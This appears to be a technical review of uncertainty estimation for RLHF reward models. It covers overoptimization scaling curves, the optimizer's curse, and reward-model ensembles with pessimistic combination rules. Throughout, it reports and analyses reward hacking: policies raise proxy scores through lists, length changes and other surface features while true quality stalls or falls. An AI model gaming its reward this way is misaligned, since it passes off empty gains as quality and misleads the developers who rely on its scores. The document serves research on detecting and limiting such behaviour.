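# Uncertainty Estimates for Reward Models When a Policy Is Optimized Against Them

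## Reward models and how optimization moves them off their training data

A reward model is a learned function that scores a language model's responses in place of a human judge. Training a language model on human judgments takes far more of them than a labelling team can supply, so developers collect a limited number, fit a reward model to them and use it to score everything else. They can then train the language model to write higher-scoring responses, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Or they can leave the language model unchanged, have it write many responses and keep the one with the highest score. General-purpose language models that score responses also count as reward models.

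Every score has an error, and researchers have proposed many ways to estimate how large it may be on a given response. These include measuring disagreement among several reward models, predicting a probability distribution instead of a single number, computing an interval with a stated chance of containing the true value, and flagging unfamiliar text. Such methods are easiest to justify for responses that resemble the reward model's training data. Optimization favours responses with high scores, including scores that are too high, and so produces responses unlike that data. Whether uncertainty estimates are still informative for these responses, and whether developers can use them to decide when to stop optimizing, are open questions.

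The policy is the language model being optimized, and the reference policy is the model it started from. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the true reward is the quality that developers want the score to measure. For example, a confident but wrong medical answer might have a true reward of 2 out of 10, as judged by careful readers, but a proxy reward of 8. A policy is reward hacking when it exploits errors like this one.

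### Fitting scores to comparisons

Labellers seldom give a response a number. They read a prompt and two responses and say which is better. In one pair from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the labeller preferred the second. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this pair to introduce the standard statistical treatment, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the gap between the two scores:

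$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)]\right)}$$

A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting means choosing the scores that maximize the sum of the log probabilities of the recorded choices. In practice, engineers replace the final output layer of a pretrained language model with one that returns a single number, then train the whole network on batches of pairs. If they train only the new layer, the task reduces to logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors.

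Comparison data determine only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice, so a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to that prompt. Putting an interval around a score therefore requires first choosing what the score is measured against.

### Two ways of using the score

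Reinforcement learning changes the policy's probabilities. The usual objective rewards a high average score and charges for distance from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference policy did. Its unit is the nat, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The constant $\tau$ sets the price of moving. If the policy could take any form at all, the best solution would be explicit:

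$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response keeps its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. That factor is a likelihood ratio, a response's probability under one policy divided by its probability under another. At $\tau = 1$ one extra point of score multiplies it by 2.7; at $\tau = 0.1$, by about 22,000.

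Training algorithms approach this solution in small steps. Early RLHF systems usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses that scored above the group's mean more probable and those that scored below it less probable.

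Best-of-n samples n responses from the reference policy, without training it further, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The resulting KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, a bound that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) credits to Beirami and colleagues. The bound is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Best-of-n can return only what the reference policy writes, so a strange response with a one-in-a-million chance under that policy will appear in about one of every 10,000 batches of 100. Reinforcement learning with a small $\tau$ can make the same response common. Overlap, meaning how much probability the reference policy gives to the responses another policy favours, is then poor. This makes the reward model's errors hard to check, because sampling from the reference policy almost never produces those responses.

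### Uncertainty, coverage and exchangeability

A reward model can predict a preference of 50% for two different reasons. Suppose 1,000 people compare a brief answer with a detailed one and split evenly. More labels will not change the prediction, because people want different things. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or disagreement in the labels. Suppose instead that the prompt asks for a poem in Welsh and the training data contains no Welsh. Two poems may also get equal scores, but a few hundred labelled Welsh poems would separate them. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data is added. The Bradley-Terry probability alone does not distinguish the two cases, and optimization makes epistemic uncertainty worse.

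An interval's coverage is the probability that it contains the true value. Suppose a method gives each response a range of scores, such as 6 to 8 out of 10, and careful readers then score 1,000 new responses. If their score falls within the range for 900 of them, coverage is about 90%. This figure is an average, so it could combine 800 easy responses with no misses and 200 hard ones where the range misses half the time. High coverage alone is also easy to achieve, since a range from 0 to 10 always contains the score.

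Coverage guarantees usually rest on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new examples would not change their joint distribution. Suppose a calibration set, the data held out of training to set an interval's width or a threshold, contains 500 labelled responses to one prompt, all sampled from the reference policy. If one more response is sampled from the same policy, the 501 responses are exchangeable, and the new one has a 1 in 501 chance of having the highest proxy reward, assuming no ties. If the new response is instead the best of 100 samples by proxy reward, that chance rises to 100 in 600, or one in six. Selection breaks exchangeability here even though the policy, prompt and reward model are unchanged.

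### Choosing by score also chooses errors

Most shifts between training data and use are unrelated to the model's mistakes. A classifier trained on one hospital's scans may do worse at another, but nobody picked the second hospital's patients because the classifier overrated them. Optimizing a policy against a reward model does select for responses the model overrates, because the score is quality plus error, and ranking by the sum favours a large positive error as much as high quality. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt is harmless because it leaves the ranking unchanged, so only errors that differ between responses matter, and the largest overestimates matter most. Liu, Shi and Sun therefore treat the error at the optimizer as the quantity of interest, rather than the average error over recorded comparisons.

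A Gaussian example puts numbers on this. Let a response's true quality $q$ and the reward model's error $e$ be independent standard normal variables, and let the score be $s = q + e$. The average error is zero and the typical error is one unit, which is what a test on ordinary responses would find. Now draw n responses and keep the highest score. Quality and error play identical roles in the sum, so a response with score $s$ has expected quality $s/2$ and expected error $s/2$. The score has standard deviation $\sqrt2$, which makes the expected top score $\sqrt2\,m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of n standard normals. Half of that is error. The expected overstatement is therefore

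$$\frac{\sqrt2\,m_n}{2} = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt2}$$

| n | KL bound (nats) | Expected top score | Its true quality | Overstatement | Quality if one could choose by q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With 1,000 draws, the reward model's error on the chosen response averages 2.29 units, while its error on ordinary responses averages zero. The reward model is the same in both cases, and every response came from within its training distribution.

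Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the general formula for the overstatement, $\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\,m_n$, where $V$ is the variance of the error and $\lambda$ is the share of the score's variance that is true quality. Reducing the reward model's error reduces the overstatement more than proportionally. For example, halving the typical error to 0.5 raises $\lambda$ from 1/2 to 0.8 and lowers the overstatement at n = 1,000 from 2.29 to 0.72. This effect is called the winner's curse in auctions and the optimizer's curse in decision analysis. It can occur even with a single candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers one proposed change that does harm of size $h$, measured with noise of typical size $h$, which a system accepts only if the measured gain is positive. The average error is zero before this filter and about 1.53 times $h$ among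 accepted changes.

Someone who knew both variances in the example could correct the scores by halving them, after which the chosen response would on average be as good as its score. But halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n would return the same response. For an uncertainty estimate to change the choice, it has to be larger for some responses than for others. In the table, half the apparent gain from selection is not real, but true quality still rises with n. For the true reward to fall, the example would have to differ in some way, such as having errors with heavier tails than a Gaussian's or a reward model that becomes less accurate on the responses that optimization favors.

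The second possibility is that strong optimization pushes a policy into regions of the output space that the evaluator's training data barely covers, where superficial marks of quality come to dominate the score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this effect in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Real optimization involves both this effect and pure selection, which call for different remedies.

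### The overoptimization curves

The founding measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of data points Gao and colleagues needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project instead. This served as the gold reward model, meaning a larger or better model that stands in for the true reward in an experiment. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, by best-of-n and by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

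In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. The point at which the two part company is overoptimization. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted the gold score were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separate constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The first curve is a parabola. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero, no better than the starting model, at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The second comes down more slowly: it returns to zero at $e$ times the distance of its peak, about 7.4 times the KL divergence. It also has infinite slope at the origin, and Gao and colleagues say that it probably fails there. The best-of-n curve passed a fair test. They chose its form from data up to n = 1,000,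 about 6 nats, and only afterwards ran the experiment out to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

The Gaussian example suggests a reason for the square root. Reweighting responses exponentially by score, as the ideal KL-regularized policy does, gives an expected quality of exactly $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and an expected score of exactly $2\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ in that example. Plain selection on a noisy score would produce the straight-line part of Gao's curves. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between the slope of the proxy score and $\alpha$ as reflecting noise that selection picks up, and $\beta$ as mostly reflecting failure outside the training distribution, which refitting the reward model with likelihood ratios tries to undo. Their experiment does not separate the two causes.

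Results changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For best-of-n, both constants changed roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit every size, and larger reward models did better because $\beta$ was smaller. With larger reward models, the gold score therefore peaked higher and declined later. More training data also helped, though less regularly, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, but training on four times as many new comparisons did. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

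Two of the findings make KL divergence less useful for judging how far a policy can safely be optimized. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a limit in nats that suits one method is a poor guide for another. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning reward did not raise the gold score achievable at a given divergence. The penalty acted like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

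Average scores change smoothly with optimization, but scores on a single prompt can jump around. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score almost four times that of "A sponge" but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. A curve fitted over many prompts can suggest how far to optimize on average, but it can't show which prompts will get bad answers like the one about tornadoes.

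The gold model is also a limitation of the design. It is related to the proxies, so it may share mistakes with them that a person would catch, and the design does not measure any difference between the gold score and what people want.

### The same gap in later work

How far a policy can be optimized should depend on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive this dependence from a model close to the Gaussian example, in which a policy chooses among responses with independent normal rewards, using M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. A policy that moves K nats cannot gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards. The M comparisons also involve at most 2M responses, so the gain cannot exceed the expected maximum of about 2M normal draws, which grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$.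 The achievable gain follows the lower of these two limits, roughly $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, so the sensible KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The test used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score over all n followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. For that proxy $\log M$ fitted about as well, with an R² of 0.990, and the square root was clearly better only for the larger proxies. Under either fit the gold score improves slowly with more data, since 500 times the data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by a factor of 1.4. The theory predicts a ceiling on the true reward but no decline, because its proxy is the exact average of the true reward given the data, and the scores of responses selected by such a proxy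 do not overstate their true reward on average. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured is in this sense a fault of fitted reward models, and a well-founded uncertainty estimate could in principle remove part of it.

Human ratings show the early part of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove that under gentle exponential reweighting the gain in true reward is

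$$A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} + B\,\mathrm{KL}$$

plus smaller terms. $A$ is $\sqrt2$ times the covariance of true and proxy reward divided by the proxy's standard deviation; $B$ depends on how good the responses far from the average score are. In the Gaussian example $A = 1$ and $B = 0$. Two reward models can have the same correlation with human ratings and different values of $B$, so the correlation does not settle what optimization will buy. Choi and colleagues estimated both constants from items with several human ratings each, in summarization, translation and story writing, and predicted the gain on held-out items better than $A$ alone did. They checked the forecast only up to 0.1 nats, though, far short of the 1.4 nats of best-of-10. When they trained a policy for real, the gain was about half the ideal figure at the same divergence.

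Accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to how well a reward model works when a policy is optimized against it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, conclude from a survey of reasoning tasks that accuracy may not match performance in best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and that many reward models generalize badly to new domains, difficulty levels and response formats. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared accuracy with policy performance in creative writing. They trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some of which wrote out reasoning before their verdict, to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. They then trained policies on the judges' verdicts about new pairs of stories. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on fixed data at every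 size, but produced the worse policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. One of these policies reached a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. In a separate run, a judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Increasing the judge's size helped, even past the size of the policy.

The gold judge in that study answered without written reasoning, so it may have favoured policies trained against judges that did the same. Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare 80 pairs of stories, and those policies won 42, close to an even split. The ranking of the two kinds of judge is therefore in doubt, but the mismatch between a judge's accuracy on a fixed set and the gold rating of the policy trained against it remains.

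Language models that grade against a written list of criteria show the same gap. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical questions, using one language model as the training judge and a stronger one from another family as the gold judge. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 points to 44. Yang and colleagues note that a constant bias in one judge would shift that judge's scores up or down but could not make the other judge's scores fall.

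The true reward does not always rise first, either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a run on legal reasoning in which the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scored responses while the true reward stayed near zero. The policy had increased the surface features that raised the proxy reward as far as the limit on response length allowed. A developer waiting for a peak in the true reward would have found none, and the proxy reward looked like steady progress.

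## Ensembles: reading uncertainty from disagreement

An ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same response, can give a sign that a score is too high, which a single model cannot. If the models fit the training data about equally well but give a new response very different scores, the data were not enough to determine how good that response is, and some of the scores must be wrong. The spread between the scores is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and computing it requires no new labels. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) still describes ensembling as the standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty in deep networks.

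### Combining several scores

A developer first trains k reward models for the same task, changing something random from one to the next. Each of these members then scores every response that comes up during optimization. Finally, a rule turns the k scores into the single number that best-of-n or reinforcement learning needs. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. With $r_i$ for the score from member $i$ and $\bar r$ for the average of the k scores, they are

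$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = \bar r - c\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The penalized rule subtracts the variance of the scores multiplied by a constant $c$ that the developer chooses. Taking the minimum and subtracting a penalty are both forms of pessimism, which means optimizing a cautious lower estimate of the reward instead of the best estimate. Taking the mean is not pessimistic. A single formula can cover all three rules.

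Some invented scores show how the rules differ. Five members score four answers to one prompt, and $c$ is 0.5.

| Answer | True reward | Scores from members 1 to 5 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 2.0 | 2.2, 1.8, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Overrated by member 1 | 1.5 | 8.0, 1.5, 1.5, 2.0, 2.0 | 3.00 | 1.5 | −0.15 |
| Good, but underrated by member 5 | 3.0 | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 1.0 | 2.60 | 1.0 | 2.28 |
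| Overrated by all members | 1.0 | 3.2, 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.3 | 3.10 | 2.9 | 3.09 |

Without the bottom row, the three rules choose three different answers. The mean chooses the answer that member 1 overrates, because averaging only shrinks that member's error from 6.5 points to 1.3, which is still enough to put the answer first. The minimum rejects this answer because members 2 and 3 score it accurately, at 1.5. As long as at least one member does not overrate a response, the minimum cannot exceed its true reward. But the minimum also rejects the good answer because of one low score, and chooses the plain one instead. The variance penalty happens to choose the good answer. With the bottom row included, every rule chooses the worst of the four answers, because the members agree in overrating it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that disagreement reveals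 only the errors that members do not share.

The rules also depend on how the scores are scaled and centred. Doubling every score in the table would not change which answer ranks first under the mean or the minimum, but it would multiply the variances by four. The penalized rule would then rank the plain answer (3.97) above the good one (3.92). A value of $c$ therefore suits only one scale of scores. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this problem, and many later ensembles do so.

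Centring is a subtler problem, because comparison data determine only the differences between scores. Adding a constant such as 3 to every score from member 5 would change neither its predicted preferences nor the mean's ranking. But it would accidentally make both the minimum and the variance penalty choose the good answer instead of the one that all members overrate. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that the minimum and the median are meaningless unless something fixes this constant for each member. They add a small term to the training loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls each pair's average towards zero.

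### Where the members' differences come from

The training runs in an ensemble must differ in some way, because identical runs would produce identical reward models. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, varied the data with a form of bootstrap sampling. For each member, they randomly gave every comparison a weight of 0 or 2, so each member learned from about half of the comparisons. This makes each member slightly worse than it would be if trained on all the data. Coste and colleagues preferred to train all members on all the data and vary only the fine-tuning seed, which sets the random starting values of the new output layer and the order of the examples.

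Under both schemes, all members start from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the pretraining seed, training five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Few developers could afford to do this for a large model.

Some schemes use fewer parameters by sharing most of the network between members. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and adds to each chosen weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, so training changes only a small number of parameters. Each member can then be one such adapter with its own output layer. Sharing the whole network except for the output layers, or heads, takes even fewer parameters. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) count the parameters, using $M$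 for those in the body of the network, $L$ for those in an output layer and $A$ for those in an adapter.

| What varies | Parameters to store | Passes through the body per response | Main training cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap sample or fine-tuning seed | $k(M+L)$ | k | k full fine-tuning runs |
| Pretraining seed | $k(M+L)$ | k | k pretraining runs, then k fine-tuning runs |
| LoRA adapter | $M+kL+kA$ | k | k light fine-tuning runs |
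| Head on a shared body | $M+kL$ | 1 | one fine-tuning run |

Five separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take 70 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while one body with five adapters takes little more than 14. Zhang and colleagues could not run PPO with even three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models, because they could not load them all during training. Adapters save memory but not much computation, since each response must still pass through the body once for every adapter. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still lists repeated training and inference runs as the drawback of ensembles.

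Ensembles that save compute by sharing one body performed surprisingly well. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy with PPO against the minimum of three heads on one body. That policy reached about the same gold score as one trained against three separate reward models, each of which needed three passes over the data where the shared body needed one. In best-of-n with n up to 200, Zhang and colleagues found that three LoRA adapters did as well as three separate models, provided they first fine-tuned the whole body on part of the data. An optimistic reading is that a developer can have an ensemble for very little extra compute. The results may also mean that separate copies of one pretrained model do not differ in many useful ways.

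### How well disagreement predicts error

Gleave and Irving had already found signs of this before anyone optimized a language model against an ensemble. They fine-tuned small models from DeepMind's Gopher family, with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. The ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated, meaning the predicted probabilities roughly matched how often people preferred each summary, but the disagreement among its members was much less useful.

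Gleave and Irving first tested ensembles with active learning. If members disagree on the comparisons that the ensemble has yet to learn, labelling those should raise accuracy faster than labelling comparisons at random. After 4,096 labels, it had made no significant difference. The selection rule might have been at fault, so they built a test with known answers. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth, then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities. They could then compare the variance between members with the exact error of each prediction, measured as the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities.

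The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and 0.36 for an ensemble of 42. By the paper's estimate, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variance in error. Bootstrap sampling helped slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Small ensembles measure disagreement poorly. A variance estimated from k normal draws has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$, which is 100% for three members, 71% for five and 22% for 42. But going from three members to 42 removes most of this noise, and the correlation was still weak. Adding more members therefore seems unlikely to help much, although Gleave and Irving extrapolated that thousands might be enough. The correlation more likely stayed weak because, as they also suggested, fine-tuning from one pretrained model keeps the members close to that model and therefore to each other.

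Gleave and Irving tested only one task and did not optimize a policy against their ensembles. The weak correlation they found therefore does not show whether an ensemble can restrain a policy that is moving away from the training data, where disagreement might be larger and easier to measure.

### Optimizing against an ensemble

Coste and colleagues tested this by repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment with public models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model from the AlpacaFarm project served as the gold model and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Coste and colleagues also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped, because human labellers often disagree about a quarter of the time. Each ensemble had five members with different fine-tuning seeds.

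The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average single reward model's on clean labels and about 75% higher on noisy ones. The gold score never began to fall under the minimum or the variance penalty, and it did so under the mean only with noisy labels.

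The choice of rule looks less important in a prompt-by-prompt comparison. On noisy labels, the response chosen by the mean beat a single model's choice on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty, so most of the gain in best-of-n came from having five models. Pessimism mattered more in PPO. With the smallest proxies, a policy trained on the mean beat one trained on a single reward model only 50.8% of the time, compared with 59.0% for a policy trained with the variance penalty.

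Neither pessimistic rule by itself stopped overoptimization in PPO, though the gold score declined less than it did with a single reward model. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed the decline without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times larger, 0.2, which constrained the policy so much that it lowered the final gold score.

Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement between ensemble members during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty. Optimizing the mean evidently moved the policy towards responses that only some members overrated, and the penalty prevented this. A held-out test would not have identified the vulnerable models in advance, because the single reward model with the highest validation loss was not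 overoptimized in best-of-n, while others with lower losses were. Adding a fourth member to an ensemble of three visibly improved results, but adding a fifth helped little.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a sharper version of the same result for LoRA ensembles. Adapters with random starting values were too alike. Their disagreement rose quickly over the first 50 nats of optimization, which made it hard to tell good responses from the overoptimized ones that appeared between 50 and 100 nats. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that pushes the adapters apart. It stacks one thin matrix from each adapter into one large matrix and rewards a high nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is larger when the adapters point in different directions.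 With this term, disagreement rose gradually during optimization.

Even so, a policy that optimized the mean of five such adapters clearly overoptimized on summarization, as judged by a 6-billion-parameter gold model. When Zhai and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the reward, the gold score no longer declined in an average over four runs. It ended higher, while the proxy reward ended lower. They warn that the penalty also discourages good but unusual responses. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that such a penalty made little difference when they used three ensemble members and judged the results by win rate.

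### Hacks that survived both kinds of ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues studied three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a digital assistant, and summarizing news articles. The first two used human preference labels, and the third used labels for factual consistency. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. These models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. For example, the 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

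The models' scores diverged when the models were used to select summaries. When one of them chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining seed but a different fine-tuning seed gave the same summaries 2.63, and models with a different pretraining seed gave them 2.35. The chosen summary was therefore overrated by 0.25 points compared with scores from the same pretraining run, and by 0.53 compared with scores from a different run. A fine-tuning ensemble exposes less than half of the error that a pretraining ensemble does, and it exposed less than a third for the two smaller model sizes.

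The optimization results followed the same order. The table gives the win rate of best-of-64 Reddit summaries over the reference policy, using 3-billion-parameter reward models, and the scores of dialogue policies after reinforcement learning with 220-million-parameter reward models. A larger reward model judged the outputs, and each ensemble used the mean of its members' scores.

| Reward | Best-of-64 win rate | Dialogue score, KL coefficient 0.05 | Dialogue score, KL coefficient 0.025 |
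| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | 85.3% | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Halving the KL coefficient let the policy move further from the reference policy, and all three scores fell. The pretraining ensemble's score fell the least. The source of the differences between ensemble members mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. With the pretraining ensemble, the best-of-64 win rate was 90.0% for the mean, 89.5% for the mean minus the standard deviation, and 88.3% for the minimum.

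Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the policies had learned to write, and found five habits that even the pretraining ensembles had not prevented:

- About half of the assistant's replies came to contain lists. In the preference data the figure was roughly 8%, for preferred and rejected replies alike.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Labellers had preferred longer summaries only slightly.
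- The longest sequence that these summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- They also contained fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

In each case the individual members also rewarded the habit, so the ensemble's score rose. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far away, where all members extrapolate in the same direction.

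Penalizing disagreement may not help if the members share a bias. Suppose each member has learned a bonus for length, averaging 1 point per 100 words with a standard deviation of 0.1 between members. If an answer is 500 words longer than any in the training data, those extra words add an average of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 4.5 points, and an even longer answer would score higher.

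### Why the experiments of 2023 point different ways

Coste and colleagues concluded that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n, and in PPO with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Differences in study design explain most of the disagreement.

The choice of judge probably matters most. In the experiment of Coste and colleagues, the gold model both labeled the training data and graded the results. If it overrated lists, a policy that filled its answers with lists would have looked like a success. The only errors that could show up were failures to copy the gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human choices, so their experiment could also include errors that all the reward models learned from people. They used two judges: a reward model trained on the same human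 data as the proxies, and PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model not trained on those data. Judging with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking.

The sample answers that Coste and colleagues print show that a policy with a better gold score can still give wrong answers. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeatedly called it a "major hub". The policies trained on the minimum and on the variance penalty avoided this kind of repetition, but one put Seattle-Tacoma airport 43 miles away and the other put it 70 miles east of the city. It is about 14 miles south. A policy this small may not have learned the correct distance, so these mistakes are not clear cases of reward hacking.

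Label noise also favoured the ensembles. Because the labels were flipped at random, the response with the higher gold score was still preferred about 75% of the time, whatever the responses looked like, so enough data would cancel out the noise. The noise does harm when a model happens to fit particular wrong labels, and which ones it fits can vary with the seed even though all members saw the same flipped labels. Averaging can reduce errors of this kind, and disagreement can reveal them. Human labellers, however, can share a habit such as favouring longer summaries, and every member will learn it. Coste and colleagues say that overoptimization in best-of-n was hard to observe without the added noise, so their best-of-n result depends heavily on it.

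The source of ensemble diversity can't explain why Coste and colleagues got the more favourable result. They varied only the fine-tuning seed, while Eisenstein and colleagues had more varied ensembles and still found hacks. Weaker best-of-n optimization can't explain it either, since Eisenstein and colleagues went only to best-of-64, which is about 3.2 nats. In reinforcement learning, however, Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps on the dialogue and Reddit tasks, roughly to convergence at each KL coefficient, while Coste and colleagues used 3,000 steps in most of their runs. The longer training gave the policies more time to find errors in the reward models, although Coste and colleagues extended one experiment to 10,000 steps without seeing the ensembles fail.

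The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Ensembles correct errors that depend on chance in training, and Coste and colleagues studied a setting where such errors dominate. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. As an ensemble of independently drawn reward models grows, the result of optimizing its mean approaches the result of optimizing the average of all the models that could have been drawn. Any bias in that average remains.

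Combining models from different developers can give an ensemble more variety than changing seeds does. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a trial in which four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, judged solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was their average log probability of answering "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. This reward rose more smoothly than the reward from a single judge. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the model being trained. The trial also used only the mean, and a minimum or a variance penalty might have done better.

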